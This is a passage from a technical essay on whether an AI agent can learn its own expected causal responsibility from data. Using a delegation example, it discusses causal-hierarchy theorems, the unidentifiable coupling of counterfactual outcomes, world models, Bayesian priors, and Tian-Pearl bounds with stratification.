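Under the no-effect model, a treated patient who died would have died anyway, so the doctor who prescribed the treatment has no but-for responsibility. Under the opposite-effects model, the treatment killed that patient and every other treated patient who died, all of whom would otherwise have lived. The doctor could also take credit for every treated patient who survived. A court that asks whether the patient would more probably than not have lived untreated would find against the doctor only under the opposite-effects model.

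Before the doctor acts, the expected but-for responsibility for prescribing also depends on the model. It is 0 under the no-effect model and 1/2 under the opposite-effects model. Interventional blameworthiness is 0 under both because the treatment leaves the death rate at 1/2.

### Shifting probability between cases

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that almost every causal model has a rival that gives the same results in every experiment but different counterfactuals. A single pair of models is not enough to prove this, so they use a general method for constructing rivals. It moves a small amount of probability between settings of the noise, which changes a model's counterfactuals without changing the results of any experiment.

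In the delegation table, for example, we can subtract a small probability ε from the jobs that only the contractor would fail and ε from the jobs that only the agent would fail. We then add ε to the jobs that both would fail and ε to the jobs that neither would fail.

| If delegated (F_a) | If the agent does it (F_b) | Original probability | After the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | succeeds | 0.2 | 0.2 − ε |
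| succeeds | fails | 0.1 | 0.1 − ε |
| fails | fails | 0.1 | 0.1 + ε |
| succeeds | succeeds | 0.6 | 0.6 + ε |

The failure rate under delegation is still (0.2 − ε) + (0.1 + ε) = 0.3, and the agent's own failure rate is still (0.1 − ε) + (0.1 + ε) = 0.2. However, expected but-for responsibility has dropped from 0.2 to 0.2 − ε. Setting ε to 0.1 gives the alternative table.

Bareinboim and colleagues make such a shift in their model of a drug that doctors prescribe mainly to patients with hypertension. Some patients in the model would survive only with hypertension, and others only without it. Moving a probability of 0.005 out of each group doesn't change the probability of any observation or experimental result, but it raises the probability that a patient would survive either way by 0.005.

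A general proof has to deal with two complications, which are easiest to see in the construction in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021). One is that the log must also stay the same. Applied to delegation, the construction changes only what would happen if the agent delegated jobs that it would ordinarily keep, and the log never contains those results.

The other complication is that experiments can also set further variables in the model, such as the time a job takes or the complaints that follow a failure. Changing F_a alone could alter the results of those experiments. Ibeling and Icard therefore choose two sets of jobs with opposite values of both F_a and F_b. They take an equal amount of probability from each set and swap the whole response to delegation, including the equations for everything that happens later. The swap changes only how responses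 to the two actions are paired. Experiments that delegate the jobs still draw on the same mixture of responses, and experiments that do not delegate them use none of the swapped equations.

This works whenever each action could either succeed or fail among the jobs the agent would ordinarily keep. Nearly all models satisfy this condition, because it excludes only probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

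### When the outcome is certain

The method fails when there is nothing to exchange. In Bareinboim and colleagues' example, a coin flip sets X, and Y copies X. Any model that matches the experiments must make Y copy X in every case, so the experiments determine all the counterfactuals.

The equivalent for delegation would be a contractor that always fails and an agent that always succeeds. A trial would find failure rates of 1 and 0, so every job would fail under a and succeed under b, and expected but-for responsibility would be exactly 1. Ibeling and Icard point out that the same holds for any fully deterministic model, because each experiment has only one possible result.

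This exception may matter more in practice than "measure zero" suggests. Engineers often try to make their systems deterministic, rather than drawing them at random from a smooth distribution. For example, a permission check may be designed to refuse every request that lacks a password. In the delegation table, too, each kind of job has a fixed result under each action. If the agent recorded the kind of every job, the failure rates in a trial within each kind would all be 0 or 1, which would determine the coupling. The theorem gives no estimate of how many real systems are like this.

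### What experiments can verify

Ibeling and Icard prove that an agent cannot discover by experiment that it is in one of these exceptional situations, at least not by statistical means. They replace measure with topology, the mathematics of which points lie near which others. This also avoids the common criticism that measure-zero results depend on the choice of measure.

Ibeling and Icard use a lenient standard of verification. A hypothesis is verifiable if there is a series of statistical tests with two properties. If the hypothesis is true, the probability of accepting it approaches 1 as data accumulate. If it is false, the probability of accepting it never exceeds a fixed limit, however much data there is. They also let the investigator sample from every conceivable experiment.

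Under this standard, a hypothesis about experimental results is verifiable exactly when it forms an open set, meaning that if it is true of some set of probabilities, it is also true of all sufficiently similar ones. Ibeling and Icard show that the models in which rung two determines all of rung three form a meagre set, a topological counterpart of a set of measure zero. In this space, a meagre set contains no nonempty open set, so no experiment can verify that the true model belongs to it.

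Knowing that the agent never fails at its own jobs would be enough to settle the coupling in the delegation case. A test might accept this claim after a million successes in a row, but an agent that fails once in a billion jobs would almost certainly pass the same test. The opposite claim, that the agent sometimes fails, can be verified by a single failure.

Ibeling and Icard conclude that any assumption strong enough to permit arbitrary counterfactual inferences from experiments cannot itself be verified by experiment. The reasons for accepting it have to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the system works. For example, an engineer may have good grounds for calling a permission check deterministic from reading its code, rather than from measuring its success rate.

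Their version also extends the theorem to models with infinitely many variables, and it holds even if the investigator knows the order in which the variables occur. Unlike the original theorem, it identifies particular questions that experiments leave open.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rung three fails to collapse if even one of its questions remains open, so many of its other questions can still have definite answers. Bareinboim and colleagues state as a corollary that answering questions on one rung requires knowledge from that rung or higher, and Yang and Bareinboim (2025) repeat this in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*. Taken literally, the corollary is too strong. In their closing discussion, Bareinboim and colleagues make the more careful claim that information from one rung almost never guarantees answers to all the relevant questions on higher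 rungs.

One rung-three question with a definite answer concerns the jobs that the agent ordinarily delegates. How many of them would have failed if the agent had kept them? Yang and Bareinboim class questions of this form as counterfactual, because they combine what the agent would naturally do with the result of doing something else. Suppose again that the agent keeps the password jobs, which are 20 percent of the total, never fails at them, and delegates the rest. In the trial, its failure rate over all jobs is 0.2. If q is the unknown failure rate for the delegated jobs, then

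0.2 = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × q

and q is 0.25. The log and the trial together answer the question exactly.

A closely related question, whether the agent would also have failed the jobs that the contractor failed, has no such answer. The contractor failed one in eight of the delegated jobs, and the agent would have failed a quarter of them. All of the contractor's failures might be among that quarter, or none, so the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Both questions are on rung three and concern the same jobs. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) therefore examines how to classify each causal quantity separately.

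The theorem also allows any structural causal model over the same variables to be the true one, however implausible its equations. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the result as a general proof that causal inference is impossible, since much of their field is the study of which added assumptions make it possible. Some restrictions on the class of models make counterfactuals identifiable. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes an extreme case in which the structure of language models makes all three rungs coincide, at least for questions that condition only on the model's root variable.

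Building the model from neural networks is not a restriction of this kind, because the networks can represent the rival models as easily as the true one. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) shows that structural causal models made of neural networks can match other structural causal models on all three rungs. It also proves a version of the hierarchy theorem for these networks.

The theorem also does not establish how far apart the rival answers are. In the patient example, they are 0 and 1. But suppose delegated jobs fail 30 percent of the time and jobs the agent does itself fail 0.1 percent of the time. Rung three does not collapse, but expected but-for responsibility must lie between 0.299 and 0.3, a range narrow enough that an agent could ignore the uncertainty for most purposes.

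Counting the rivals does not show how far apart their answers are either. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) repeats a construction much like the patient example m times, with a separate choice between two mechanisms each time. This gives 2^m different sets of counterfactual answers that no ordinary experiment can separate. For ten patients, there would be 1,024 sets. If each patient's outcome could depend on any combination of the ten treatments, there would be 2^100. These figures measure how much information is missing, but many rivals could still give nearly the same value for the one quantity an agent cares about.

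### A separate argument for each measure

To show that experiments do not determine a particular measure of responsibility, one therefore has to produce two models that predict the same results for every observation and experiment but give the measure different values. Citing the theorem and noting that the measure belongs to rung three is not enough.

The shift by ε gives such a pair for but-for responsibility. Ibeling and Icard prove the general theorem for P(F_a = 1, F_b = 0), provided both results are possible under each action in the relevant cases. They prove similar theorems for the probability of necessity and four related quantities. The same pair of models works for Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame if the only variables are the action, the result and noise. With more variables, degree of blame needs a separate argument.

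The same shift can leave other rung-three expressions unchanged. For example, it subtracts ε from both the probability that only the contractor would fail and the probability that only the agent would fail, so their difference stays at 0.1.

Expected harm can go either way. When success is worth 1 and failure 0, a trial leaves it open. Now suppose instead that delegating a job always loses the owner either 3 or 5 units, with equal probability, while the agent's own work loses either 0 or 2, also with equal probability. A trial cannot show how these losses pair up:

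- The jobs that lose 5 when delegated might be the ones that lose 2 when the agent does them. Delegating then costs an extra 3 units on every job.
- They might instead be the ones that lose nothing when the agent does them. Delegating then costs an extra 5 units on half the jobs and an extra 1 on the other half.

Expected harm is 3 in both cases. Delegating is worse for every job, so there are no benefits to discard before averaging, and the average harm is the difference between the average losses. In this example, an agent could therefore apply a limit on expected harm using trial data alone, even though rung three has not collapsed. It could not do the same with a limit on the probability of causing more than 4 units of harm, because that probability is 0 under one pairing and 1/2 under the other.

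## What a learned world model can and cannot say about the agent's own blame

An agent that has trained a world model holds one of the many models that fit its data, and it could simply read its expected responsibility off that one. The case against trusting the result has two premises:

1. Expected but-for responsibility, P(F_a = 1, F_b = 0), depends on the coupling of F_a and F_b, which the two failure rates do not determine.
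2. Training data constrain what a world model predicts for each action, but not how the outcomes of different actions pair up in the same case.

If both are true, two world models can fit the training data equally well but give different values for the measure. A trained model's value then depends partly on something other than the data.

The argument does not apply to interventional blameworthiness, which the agent can calculate directly from the failure rates that its model predicts.

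The claim about training data depends on what the data record. Logs and ordinary trials record the outcome of only one action per job. If an engineer could rewind a job and run it again with the other action, the records would contain both outcomes, and a model could learn how they are paired. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), which studies this problem for models of physical systems, notes that paired outcomes are rarely available outside simulation.

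The conclusion also assumes that the right pairing doesn't come from outside the data. An engineer who knows how the jobs work could build the pairing into the model. The agent's answer would then be right because of the engineer's knowledge, and the model's good fit to the training data would add no support for it.

The standard definition of a world model already leaves the coupling out. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, write it as

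p(next state, next observation, reward | state, action)

This formula contains only one action. It gives the probability of failure if the agent delegates and the probability of failure if the agent does not, but not the joint probability of the two outcomes.

The field's use of the word "counterfactual" can obscure the difference between predicting the effect of an action and working out what would have happened if a past action had been different. Zidan and colleagues describe driving systems that simulate "counterfactual futures" before committing to a trajectory. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) likewise says a world model should support "counterfactual imagination", in a passage about predicting how the environment changes under intervention. Predicting the result of an action the agent has not yet taken is a rung-two task. A model can do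 it perfectly and still contain no information about whether a failed job would have succeeded if another agent had done it.

### Untried actions and misleading logs

The missing coupling is easy to confuse with two ordinary shortages of data. The first is sampling error, which shrinks as the agent collects more of the same data. The second occurs when the agent has never tried an action, or has tried it only in unrepresentative cases. A suitable experiment helps with this second shortage, but more of the same data does not.

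*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about untried actions that concerns blame. When an agent plans with a world model and does badly, the fault may lie in its decision-making or in the model's predictions. The paper examines whether the agent's record can show how much of the loss to assign to each.

In their example, the agent chooses among actions 0, 1 and 2, and receives a reward of 1 if it reaches a good state and 0 otherwise. Its world model predicts that every action leads to a bad state. Its planner compares only actions 0 and 1, and takes action 0 if they tie. The agent therefore always takes action 0 and always receives 0, as the model predicted. In reality, action 2 always reaches the good state, and action 1 reaches it with some probability p.

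With a correct world model, the same planner would take action 1 and receive p on average, so the world model's errors account for p of the loss. The remaining 1 − p comes from the planner, which never considers action 2. Most of the fault therefore lies with the world model only when p is above 0.5.

The agent's record is the same for every value of p. Zhu and colleagues prove that any estimate, from such a record, of how blame splits between the planner and the model can be wrong by at least half the total loss on average, however long the record is. An agent could do as well by always splitting the blame equally. Comparing the model's predictions with the record would not reveal the problem, because the predictions are exactly right for the only action the agent takes.

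Trying action 1 repeatedly would reveal p. More generally, if returns lie between 0 and 1, 1,000 episodes under each of the policies being compared would be enough to estimate the world model's share to within about 0.1, with 95 percent confidence. One of those policies is the one the planner would choose if it had a correct world model, so someone must be able to supply that policy.

An experiment is enough to estimate both shares, because each is a difference between average returns. The split proposed by Zhu and colleagues is therefore an interventional (rung-two) quantity, although they call it a "counterfactual attribution". Gains in some cases offset losses in others, as with interventional blameworthiness. The world model's share can be negative if wrong predictions happen to steer a poor planner towards good actions.

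A world model can also be wrong about an action that appears often in the data. *Counterfactual World Models* gives an example in which a hidden factor is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the outcome equals that factor. An operator who can see the factor chooses the matching action 90 percent of the time. A world model trained without the factor will learn that action +1 produces an average outcome of 0.8 and action −1 an average of −0.8, although the action has no effect. A model trained on the log of delegated jobs can be wrong in the same way when the agent recognises the password jobs and keeps them.

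Both problems disappear if the logged actions depend only on information that the world model also has, plus independent randomness that gives every action of interest a chance of being chosen. Choosing the action for each job by coin flip meets this condition. An agent that trains on enough randomised jobs can therefore learn the failure rates of 0.3 and 0.2 to any desired accuracy.

### What remains when every prediction is right

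Suppose the world model has learned the exact distribution of outcomes for every action. *Counterfactual World Models* shows that this still doesn't determine what a different action would have led to in an individual case. Let the outcome under action a be a number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Action b would also give U in one possible world, but 1 − U in another. As with the two models of the medical treatment, no ordinary experiment can tell these worlds apart. If the agent takes a and observes 0.9, the outcome under b would have been 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second.

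The paper also calculates that, because of this uncertainty, no method can guarantee an average squared error below 1/12 in both worlds. Always answering 1/2 achieves that figure. An observer who had not seen the outcome under a could also answer 1/2, so seeing that outcome does not lower the error the agent can guarantee when estimating what would have happened otherwise.

A more sophisticated model might seem to avoid this. Many generative world models draw random noise and pass it through a function that depends on the state and the action. If the function is reversible, the agent can recover the noise from the observed outcome, then run the function again with the same noise and a different action. This looks just like abduction, action and prediction.

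Nothing in the training ties the noise under one action to the noise under another. Suppose a model predicts where a vehicle will stop, and its noise is a horizontal displacement that is equally likely to point in any direction. If the model is altered to rotate this displacement by 180 degrees under action b only, the cloud of predicted stopping points under b stays the same, because it is symmetrical in every direction. The predictions under a don't change either. But if the vehicle stopped one metre north of its average position under a, the original model implies that it would have stopped one metre north of the average under b, while the altered model implies one metre south.

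*Counterfactual World Models* proves this for reversible models in general. Anyone can relabel the noise separately for each action, using any rule that preserves the noise's distribution, and every prediction will stay the same. The counterfactuals usually change, unless the relabelling is the same for all actions, in which case it cancels out. No score that depends only on predictions can therefore show that recovered noise represents the same physical disturbance under both actions. The exception is a system with no randomness, where there is nothing to relabel. (For some physical systems, an assumption about how disturbances act can supply the missing correspondence, and the paper builds a method on it.)

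A larger network does not remove the difficulty either. It can represent more of the rival models but still provides no way to choose between them, as the neural version of the hierarchy theorem in *The Causal-Neural Connection* implies.

The paper addresses this by restricting the networks to those consistent with a known causal diagram, which records which variables affect which. This restriction can be enough to work out the effects of actions from observational data. It would not help with delegation, because the original and alternative tables of job kinds have the same diagram. In both, the action and the kind of job determine whether the job fails.

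### One learned model, three answers

The problem is easy to reproduce with a simulator. Suppose the agent's world model has learned both failure rates exactly: 0.3 for jobs the agent delegates and 0.2 for jobs it keeps. To simulate a job, the model draws a random number u between 0 and 1, and the job fails if u is below the failure rate for the chosen action.

To find out how often delegation makes the difference, the agent simulates many delegated jobs and then replays each one with the action changed to b. It has to decide which random number to use in the replay:

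| Number used in the replay under b | Jobs that fail under a and succeed under b | P(F_a = 1, F_b = 0) | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same number, u | u from 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.1 | 1/3 |
| The reversed number, 1 − u | All with u below 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| A fresh number | u below 0.3 and the fresh number at least 0.2 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.8 |

Suppose a job with u = 0.15 fails when delegated. If it is replayed without delegation and with the same u, it fails again, so delegation seems to have made no difference. If the replay instead uses the reversed value, 1 − u = 0.85, the job succeeds, and delegation seems to be at fault.

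All three procedures simulate failures in 30 percent of delegated jobs and 20 percent of jobs the agent keeps, and they would get the same score on any test of predictive accuracy. Yet an agent with a limit of 0.15 on its expected responsibility would delegate under the first procedure and refuse to delegate under the other two. If the original table describes the real jobs, the correct expected responsibility is 0.2, which none of the three procedures gives.

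Programmers often use the same number u for both actions by restarting the simulator with the same seed, the starting value from which a computer generates its random numbers. This does not hold everything else about a real job fixed, because u does not represent any fact about the job, such as a corrupted file or a missing password. The rule that low numbers mean failure under both actions is a convention, and a simulator in which high numbers mean failure under b would be just as accurate.

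Small programming choices can change the answer without anyone noticing. Suppose delegating a job requires one extra random draw, to choose a contractor. The replay under b skips that draw, so each later step gets a different number, as if the numbers were fresh, even though the seed is the same.

Repeating the simulation doesn't help either. A simulator restarted from the same seed returns the same verdict on the same job every time, and running it with a million seeds will estimate 0.1 very precisely. These results show only that the program applies its own convention consistently. A replay is evidence about a real job if we have independent reason to think that the simulator's random numbers play the same role as the real causes of failure. An engineer might have such a reason after reading the code of the agent's environment.

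### A prior that the data never change

A Bayesian agent starts with a probability distribution over possible models, called a prior, and updates it as data arrive. It always has a value for its expected responsibility, which it gets by calculating the responsibility measure under each model and averaging the results, weighted by each model's probability.

Updating cannot improve the agent's belief about the coupling once it knows the failure rates, however. To compare two models, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the models give to the data:

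new odds = old odds × P(data | original table) / P(data | alternative table)

Under randomised assignment, the two tables give the same probability to every possible set of trial results, so the ratio of the two probabilities is always 1. If the agent starts out thinking the tables are equally likely, it will still think so after ten million jobs, and its expected responsibility will be 0.15, the average of 0.2 and 0.1.

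An agent that considers every coupling may instead spread its belief evenly over the range that the failure rates allow, from 0.1 to 0.3. Its expected responsibility is then the midpoint, 0.2, with a central 95 percent interval from 0.105 to 0.295. More trials will not change the estimate or narrow the interval.

The estimate can change as the agent learns the failure rates, even though it learns nothing about the coupling. Suppose the agent starts with a uniform prior over all ways of dividing probability among the four pairs of results. Its expected responsibility starts at 1/4 and settles at 0.2 as the trial results come in. The whole change comes from learning that the failure rates are 0.3 and 0.2.

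An agent whose prior treats the contractor's failures as independent of its own will settle on an estimate of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, with no remaining uncertainty. If the original table is correct, this estimate is wrong, and no randomised trial will reveal the error. Two agents with different priors can therefore share all their data and make the same forecasts, yet permanently disagree about how much responsibility they expect to bear.

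Calculating the average is reasonable on Bayesian grounds, because expected responsibility is supposed to reflect the agent's beliefs and the agent must act on some number. But this does not justify treating the average as something the agent has learned from experience. A prior can also rest on real knowledge, for example that the contractor works with the same files as the agent and so probably fails on many of the same jobs. The strength of the estimate then depends on how strong that knowledge is. If someone chose the prior only for convenience, they also decided, perhaps unknowingly, whether the agent would stay within a limit of 0.15.

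### What capable agents must learn

Some theorems show that an agent must have learned a model of its world to perform well across many situations. They guarantee knowledge only up to rung two, so they don't imply that a sufficiently capable agent must also know the coupling.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider agents that still choose well after their environment changes, and they model each change as an intervention on the environment's variables. They prove that, for almost every decision task of the type they study, the agent's best policies under all such changes determine a causal Bayesian network of the variables that affect its utility. A causal Bayesian network consists of a causal diagram and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. If the policies are slightly worse than the best ones, they determine the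 network only approximately, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall.

The proof finds these probabilities by looking for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent's utilities make it carry an umbrella when the probability of rain exceeds 0.4. An investigator wants to know the probability of rain, p, in ordinary weather. The investigator tells the agent that rain is certain with probability q and that otherwise the weather is ordinary, then raises q gradually. If the agent starts carrying the umbrella at q = 0.25, then

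0.25 + 0.75 × p = 0.4

and p is 0.2. The agent's choices reveal the probability even if it never states one.

Richens and Everitt describe the set of best policies as "L2-complete", meaning it is enough to answer every rung-two question about the variables. Their causal Bayesian networks contain no equations that specify what would happen in each case under each action. Applied to delegation, such a network would give a failure probability of 0.3 for a and 0.2 for b, but would not show which failures coincide.

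The umbrella example allows one kind of counterfactual. An agent that got wet without an umbrella would have stayed dry with one, because carrying an umbrella does not affect the rain. Its expected but-for responsibility for getting wet is therefore the probability of rain, 0.2. This works because the theorem assumes that the decision does not influence the environment and that the utility function is known. Together, these assumptions supply the equation that links the outcomes of the two choices. Delegation does not meet them, because the choice of who does the job affects whether it fails, through a process the agent has not fully observed. Richens and Everitt expect their results to extend to tasks of that kind, but an extended theorem that recovered the same type of network would still not determine how the outcomes of the two choices are linked.

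"Robust agents learn causal world models" notes that formal definitions of harm and intention require causal models, which critics doubt anyone can learn in practice. It replies that robust agents must already contain such models. This is a good answer for interventional blameworthiness, but expected harm, as Richens, Beard and Thompson define it, requires more than a causal Bayesian network generally contains.

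Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents whose actions do change the environment. Their agents pursue goals that are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another. If an agent does reasonably well at a wide enough range of these goals, its policy determines the approximate probability of each next state, given the current state and action.

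The method again forces a choice. In the delegation case, an investigator could offer the agent two goals for the next hundred delegated jobs, either that at most k fail or that more than k fail. The agent's first action commits it to one goal, and a capable agent will usually choose the more probable one. If the failure rate is 0.3, then as k increases, the agent should switch from the second goal to the first near k = 30, so the investigator can estimate the failure rate from the switching point.

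If p is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered value is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in one sequence, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n = 101 and about 0.007 when n = 10,001.

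The guarantee is weaker for rare events, which matter a lot when the concern is serious harm. If the failure probability is 0.001, the same formula with n = 101 allows an error of about 0.005, nearly five times the true value. Richens, Abel and colleagues accordingly note that an agent can be capable without having learned about some improbable transitions.

They also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any of these probabilities. One example is an agent that assigns one job at a time and tries only to complete that job. It needs to know that it fails less often than the contractor, but it would make the same choices if its own failure rate were 0.02 and the contractor's were 0.03. Such an agent might perform perfectly and still be unable to calculate even its interventional blameworthiness.

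*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise their choices and agents that see only part of their environment. The theorem applies to a randomising agent only if it succeeds at more than half the best possible rate, and the recovered model is less accurate than the one obtained from a deterministic agent. The recovered model is still a set of transition probabilities.

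Results of this kind do not extend to the coupling because whether an agent achieves a goal depends only on what actually happens, and each step involves only one action. Two environments with the same transition probabilities therefore give every policy the same chance of success at every such goal. The same policies are best in both, even if the environments differ in what would have happened under other actions. An agent could become as capable as possible by this standard without needing the right coupling, so its success is not evidence that it has found the right one.

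### A blame model learned from data

Well before these theorems appeared, Hammond and Belle's *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (2018) proposed a system for learning a model of blame from data, the first of its kind to their knowledge. They used Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of blameworthiness and tested the system against human judgement in three settings: lung cancer staging, managing a team, and trolley problems, in which someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.

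The system learns a probability distribution over variables describing the context in which someone makes a decision, the decision itself and its outcomes. It stores the distribution in a probabilistic sentential decision diagram, where basic probability queries take time proportional to the diagram's size. Users can also add background knowledge as logical constraints.

To obtain the effect of an action from records of past decisions, Hammond and Belle assume that the recorded context includes everything that directly influenced the decision. They can then calculate the probability of the outcome separately in each context and average over contexts:

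P(F_a = 1) = sum over contexts x of P(F = 1 | a, x) × P(x)

Suppose the delegation log records whether each job needs the agent's password. Password jobs make up 20 percent of jobs and always fail when delegated. The other 80 percent fail one time in eight when delegated. The formula gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3, which matches the randomised trial. But this works only if the agent has sometimes delegated password jobs. If it never has, the log has no data on how often they fail when delegated, and the agent faces the problem of untried actions again.

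The system estimates interventional blameworthiness, reduced to allow for the cost of the alternative. Accounting for cost does not require counterfactual (rung-three) information, because Hammond and Belle measure an action's cost by the expected utility of its outcomes in each context. This requires only the probability of each outcome under one action at a time. Their experiments therefore do not contradict the argument about couplings, because the measure they learned does not depend on a coupling.

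Hammond and Belle suspected that other definitions of responsibility could be built into their framework. One step in their construction prevents this for measures that need the coupling between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, the agent's beliefs are a distribution over contexts and sets of structural equations. Hammond and Belle replace this with a distribution over the values the variables take, adding the probabilities of all the sets of equations that lead to the same values. If the agent delegated a job and the job failed, this sum combines the equations under which the agent would have completed the job with those under which it would have failed too.

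## Bounds on expected responsibility from experiments and logged behaviour

The failure rates that a learned world model predicts give a range for expected but-for responsibility, but the model cannot give a single value. Sometimes the range is narrow enough to answer the agent's question. When it is not, records of other variables or of past choices can narrow it.

### The range that two failure rates allow

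Write p_a and p_b for the probability of F under each action, and let t be the probability that a job would fail under both. Leaving out the failures that b would not have avoided gives

P(F_a = 1, F_b = 0) = p_a − t

A trial leaves only t open. A job that would fail under both actions counts towards both failure rates, so t cannot exceed the smaller rate. It cannot be negative either, and if the two rates add up to more than 1, some jobs must fail under both, with a probability of at least p_a + p_b − 1. Putting the largest and smallest values of t into the equation gives

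max(0, p_a − p_b) ≤ P(F_a = 1, F_b = 0) ≤ min(p_a, 1 − p_b)

Tian and Pearl obtain the same limits and show that they are sharp. For delegation, t can be anything from 0 to 0.2, which gives the range 0.1 to 0.3.

The lower end is interventional blameworthiness. An agent that reports it as its expected but-for responsibility assumes the coupling most favourable to itself, in which the contractor would also fail every job that the agent would fail. The upper end, 0.3, applies if there is no job that both would fail.

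The width of the range is the largest possible t minus the smallest. If the failure rates add up to 1 or less, this is the smaller failure rate. If they add up to more than 1, it is the smaller success rate. Both cases fit one formula:

width = the smallest of p_a, p_b, 1 − p_a and 1 − p_b

The range is therefore never wider than 1/2, and it reaches that width only when both actions fail half the time, as in the medical example with the no-effect and opposite-effects models.

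### Rare outcomes

The width cannot exceed p_b, so a trial nearly determines expected but-for responsibility when F is rare under the alternative. Suppose p_a = 0.0002 and p_b = 0.0001. Expected responsibility is then between 0.0001 and 0.0002, so an agent with a limit of 0.001 can ignore the coupling, but an agent with a limit of 0.00015 cannot. Over a million jobs, delegation would be responsible for between 100 and 200 failures.

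The bounds on the probability of necessity can stay wide even when both failure rates are tiny. Under randomisation, this probability equals expected responsibility divided by p_a, so here it lies between 0.5 and 1. An investigator examining one of these rare failures can conclude only that the alternative would have avoided it with probability at least 0.5. Making both failure rates a thousand times smaller would not narrow this range, because the lower bound, 1 − p_b/p_a, depends only on their ratio.

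Epidemiologists call p_a/p_b the relative risk. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often treated a relative risk above 2 as a criterion for legal responsibility. If nothing confounds the comparison, a relative risk above 2 guarantees a probability of necessity above one half, but the probability can also exceed one half when the relative risk is lower. Delegation has a relative risk of 1.5, so its probability of necessity could be anywhere from 1/3 to 1, and under the original table it is 2/3.

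Rare outcomes also make the failure rates hard to estimate, but this matters less for expected responsibility, which can never exceed p_a. If 10,000 randomly delegated jobs all succeed, the agent can be 95 percent confident that p_a is below about 0.0003, and therefore that its expected responsibility is too, whatever p_b and the coupling are. Bounding the probability of necessity takes far more data because it requires a good estimate of the ratio of two tiny rates.

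### Splitting the cases into groups

A trial can narrow the range if it also records something about each job. Suppose half the jobs come from the agent's own company and half from outside clients.

| Jobs | p_a | p_b | Range for P(F_a = 1, F_b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Outside | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 to 0.1 |
| All, ignoring where they come from | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
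| All, averaging the ranges of the two groups | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

Delegation raises the failure rate by 0.4 for in-house jobs and lowers it by 0.2 for outside jobs. When the two groups are pooled, the decrease offsets part of the increase. Computing the bounds within each group first prevents this and raises the lower bound from 0.1 to 0.2.

The original table of job kinds would produce these rates if all the password jobs were in-house, all the licence jobs came from outside, and the corrupted files were split evenly between the two. That table's value of 0.2 lies within the new range, but the alternative table's value of 0.1 does not. Recording the extra variable therefore rules out the alternative table, which a trial that recorded only actions and results could not do.

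Kuroki and Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'*, proposed this kind of stratification and stressed that it needs no additional assumptions. Mueller, Li and Pearl (2021), in *Causes of Effects*, stated the main condition, that the action must not affect the variable that defines the groups. An agent could therefore group jobs by their source, but not by how long they took to complete.

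Many variables satisfy the condition but do not narrow the range. The lower end rises only if a is worse than b in some groups and better in others. The upper end falls only if the two failure rates add up to more than 1 in some groups and less than 1 in others.

An invented drug study in Mueller and colleagues shows how far the upper bound can fall. The manufacturer wants to know what share of 700 patients would recover with the drug but not without it. Among women, 1 percent of those who took the drug recovered, compared with 11 percent of those who did not. Among men, 88 percent recovered with the drug and 98 percent without it. In this example, only sex influences both the choice to take the drug and recovery. Using sex only to correct the overall recovery rates gives an upper bound of 29.7 percent. Bounding the share separately for each sex lowers the maximum to about 1 percent, because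 few women recover with the drug and few men fail to recover without it.

*General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (Shu, Lei and Li, 2026) extends the method to actions and outcomes with more than two values. Using an invented study of 900 people and a drug against diabetes, the paper bounds the share of people who would stay healthy with regular use, develop prediabetes with occasional use, and develop diabetes with no use. Each of these results has a probability above one half at its level of use, yet the share of people who would respond in all three ways could be anywhere from 0 to 55.1 percent. Taking family history into account reduces the maximum to 3.3 percent.

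An agent that knows which group a job belongs to should use the range for that group. For in-house jobs this is 0.4 to 0.5, which lies entirely outside the pooled range. Mueller and colleagues discuss a similar case and explain that the ranges don't contradict each other, because the average over all cases is a different quantity from the average over one group. Knowing the group can also settle a decision that the pooled range leaves open. If the limit on expected responsibility is 0.15, the agent must not delegate an in-house job but may delegate an outside one, under every coupling.

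To measure the typical gain from grouping, Mueller and colleagues generated 100,000 random sets of probabilities for each of four causal set-ups. The average width fell from 0.219 to 0.166 with a single two-valued covariate, and from 0.483 to 0.166 with a covariate that took 1,024 values. Both covariates left the same average uncertainty. The reduction was larger with the finer one because mixing many random groups pushes the pooled rates towards 1/2, where the range is widest, without narrowing the ranges inside the groups. If both failure rates are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the width formula gives an average of 1/6. A covariate leaves the least uncertainty when it makes the result nearly certain under at least one action.

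Fine groups can also bias the estimated lower end upward. Suppose both actions fail 20 percent of the time in every group, so the true lower end is zero. With only 20 jobs per action in each group, delegation will look worse in some groups and better in others by chance. Setting the negative differences to zero and averaging over all groups then gives a lower end of about 0.05.

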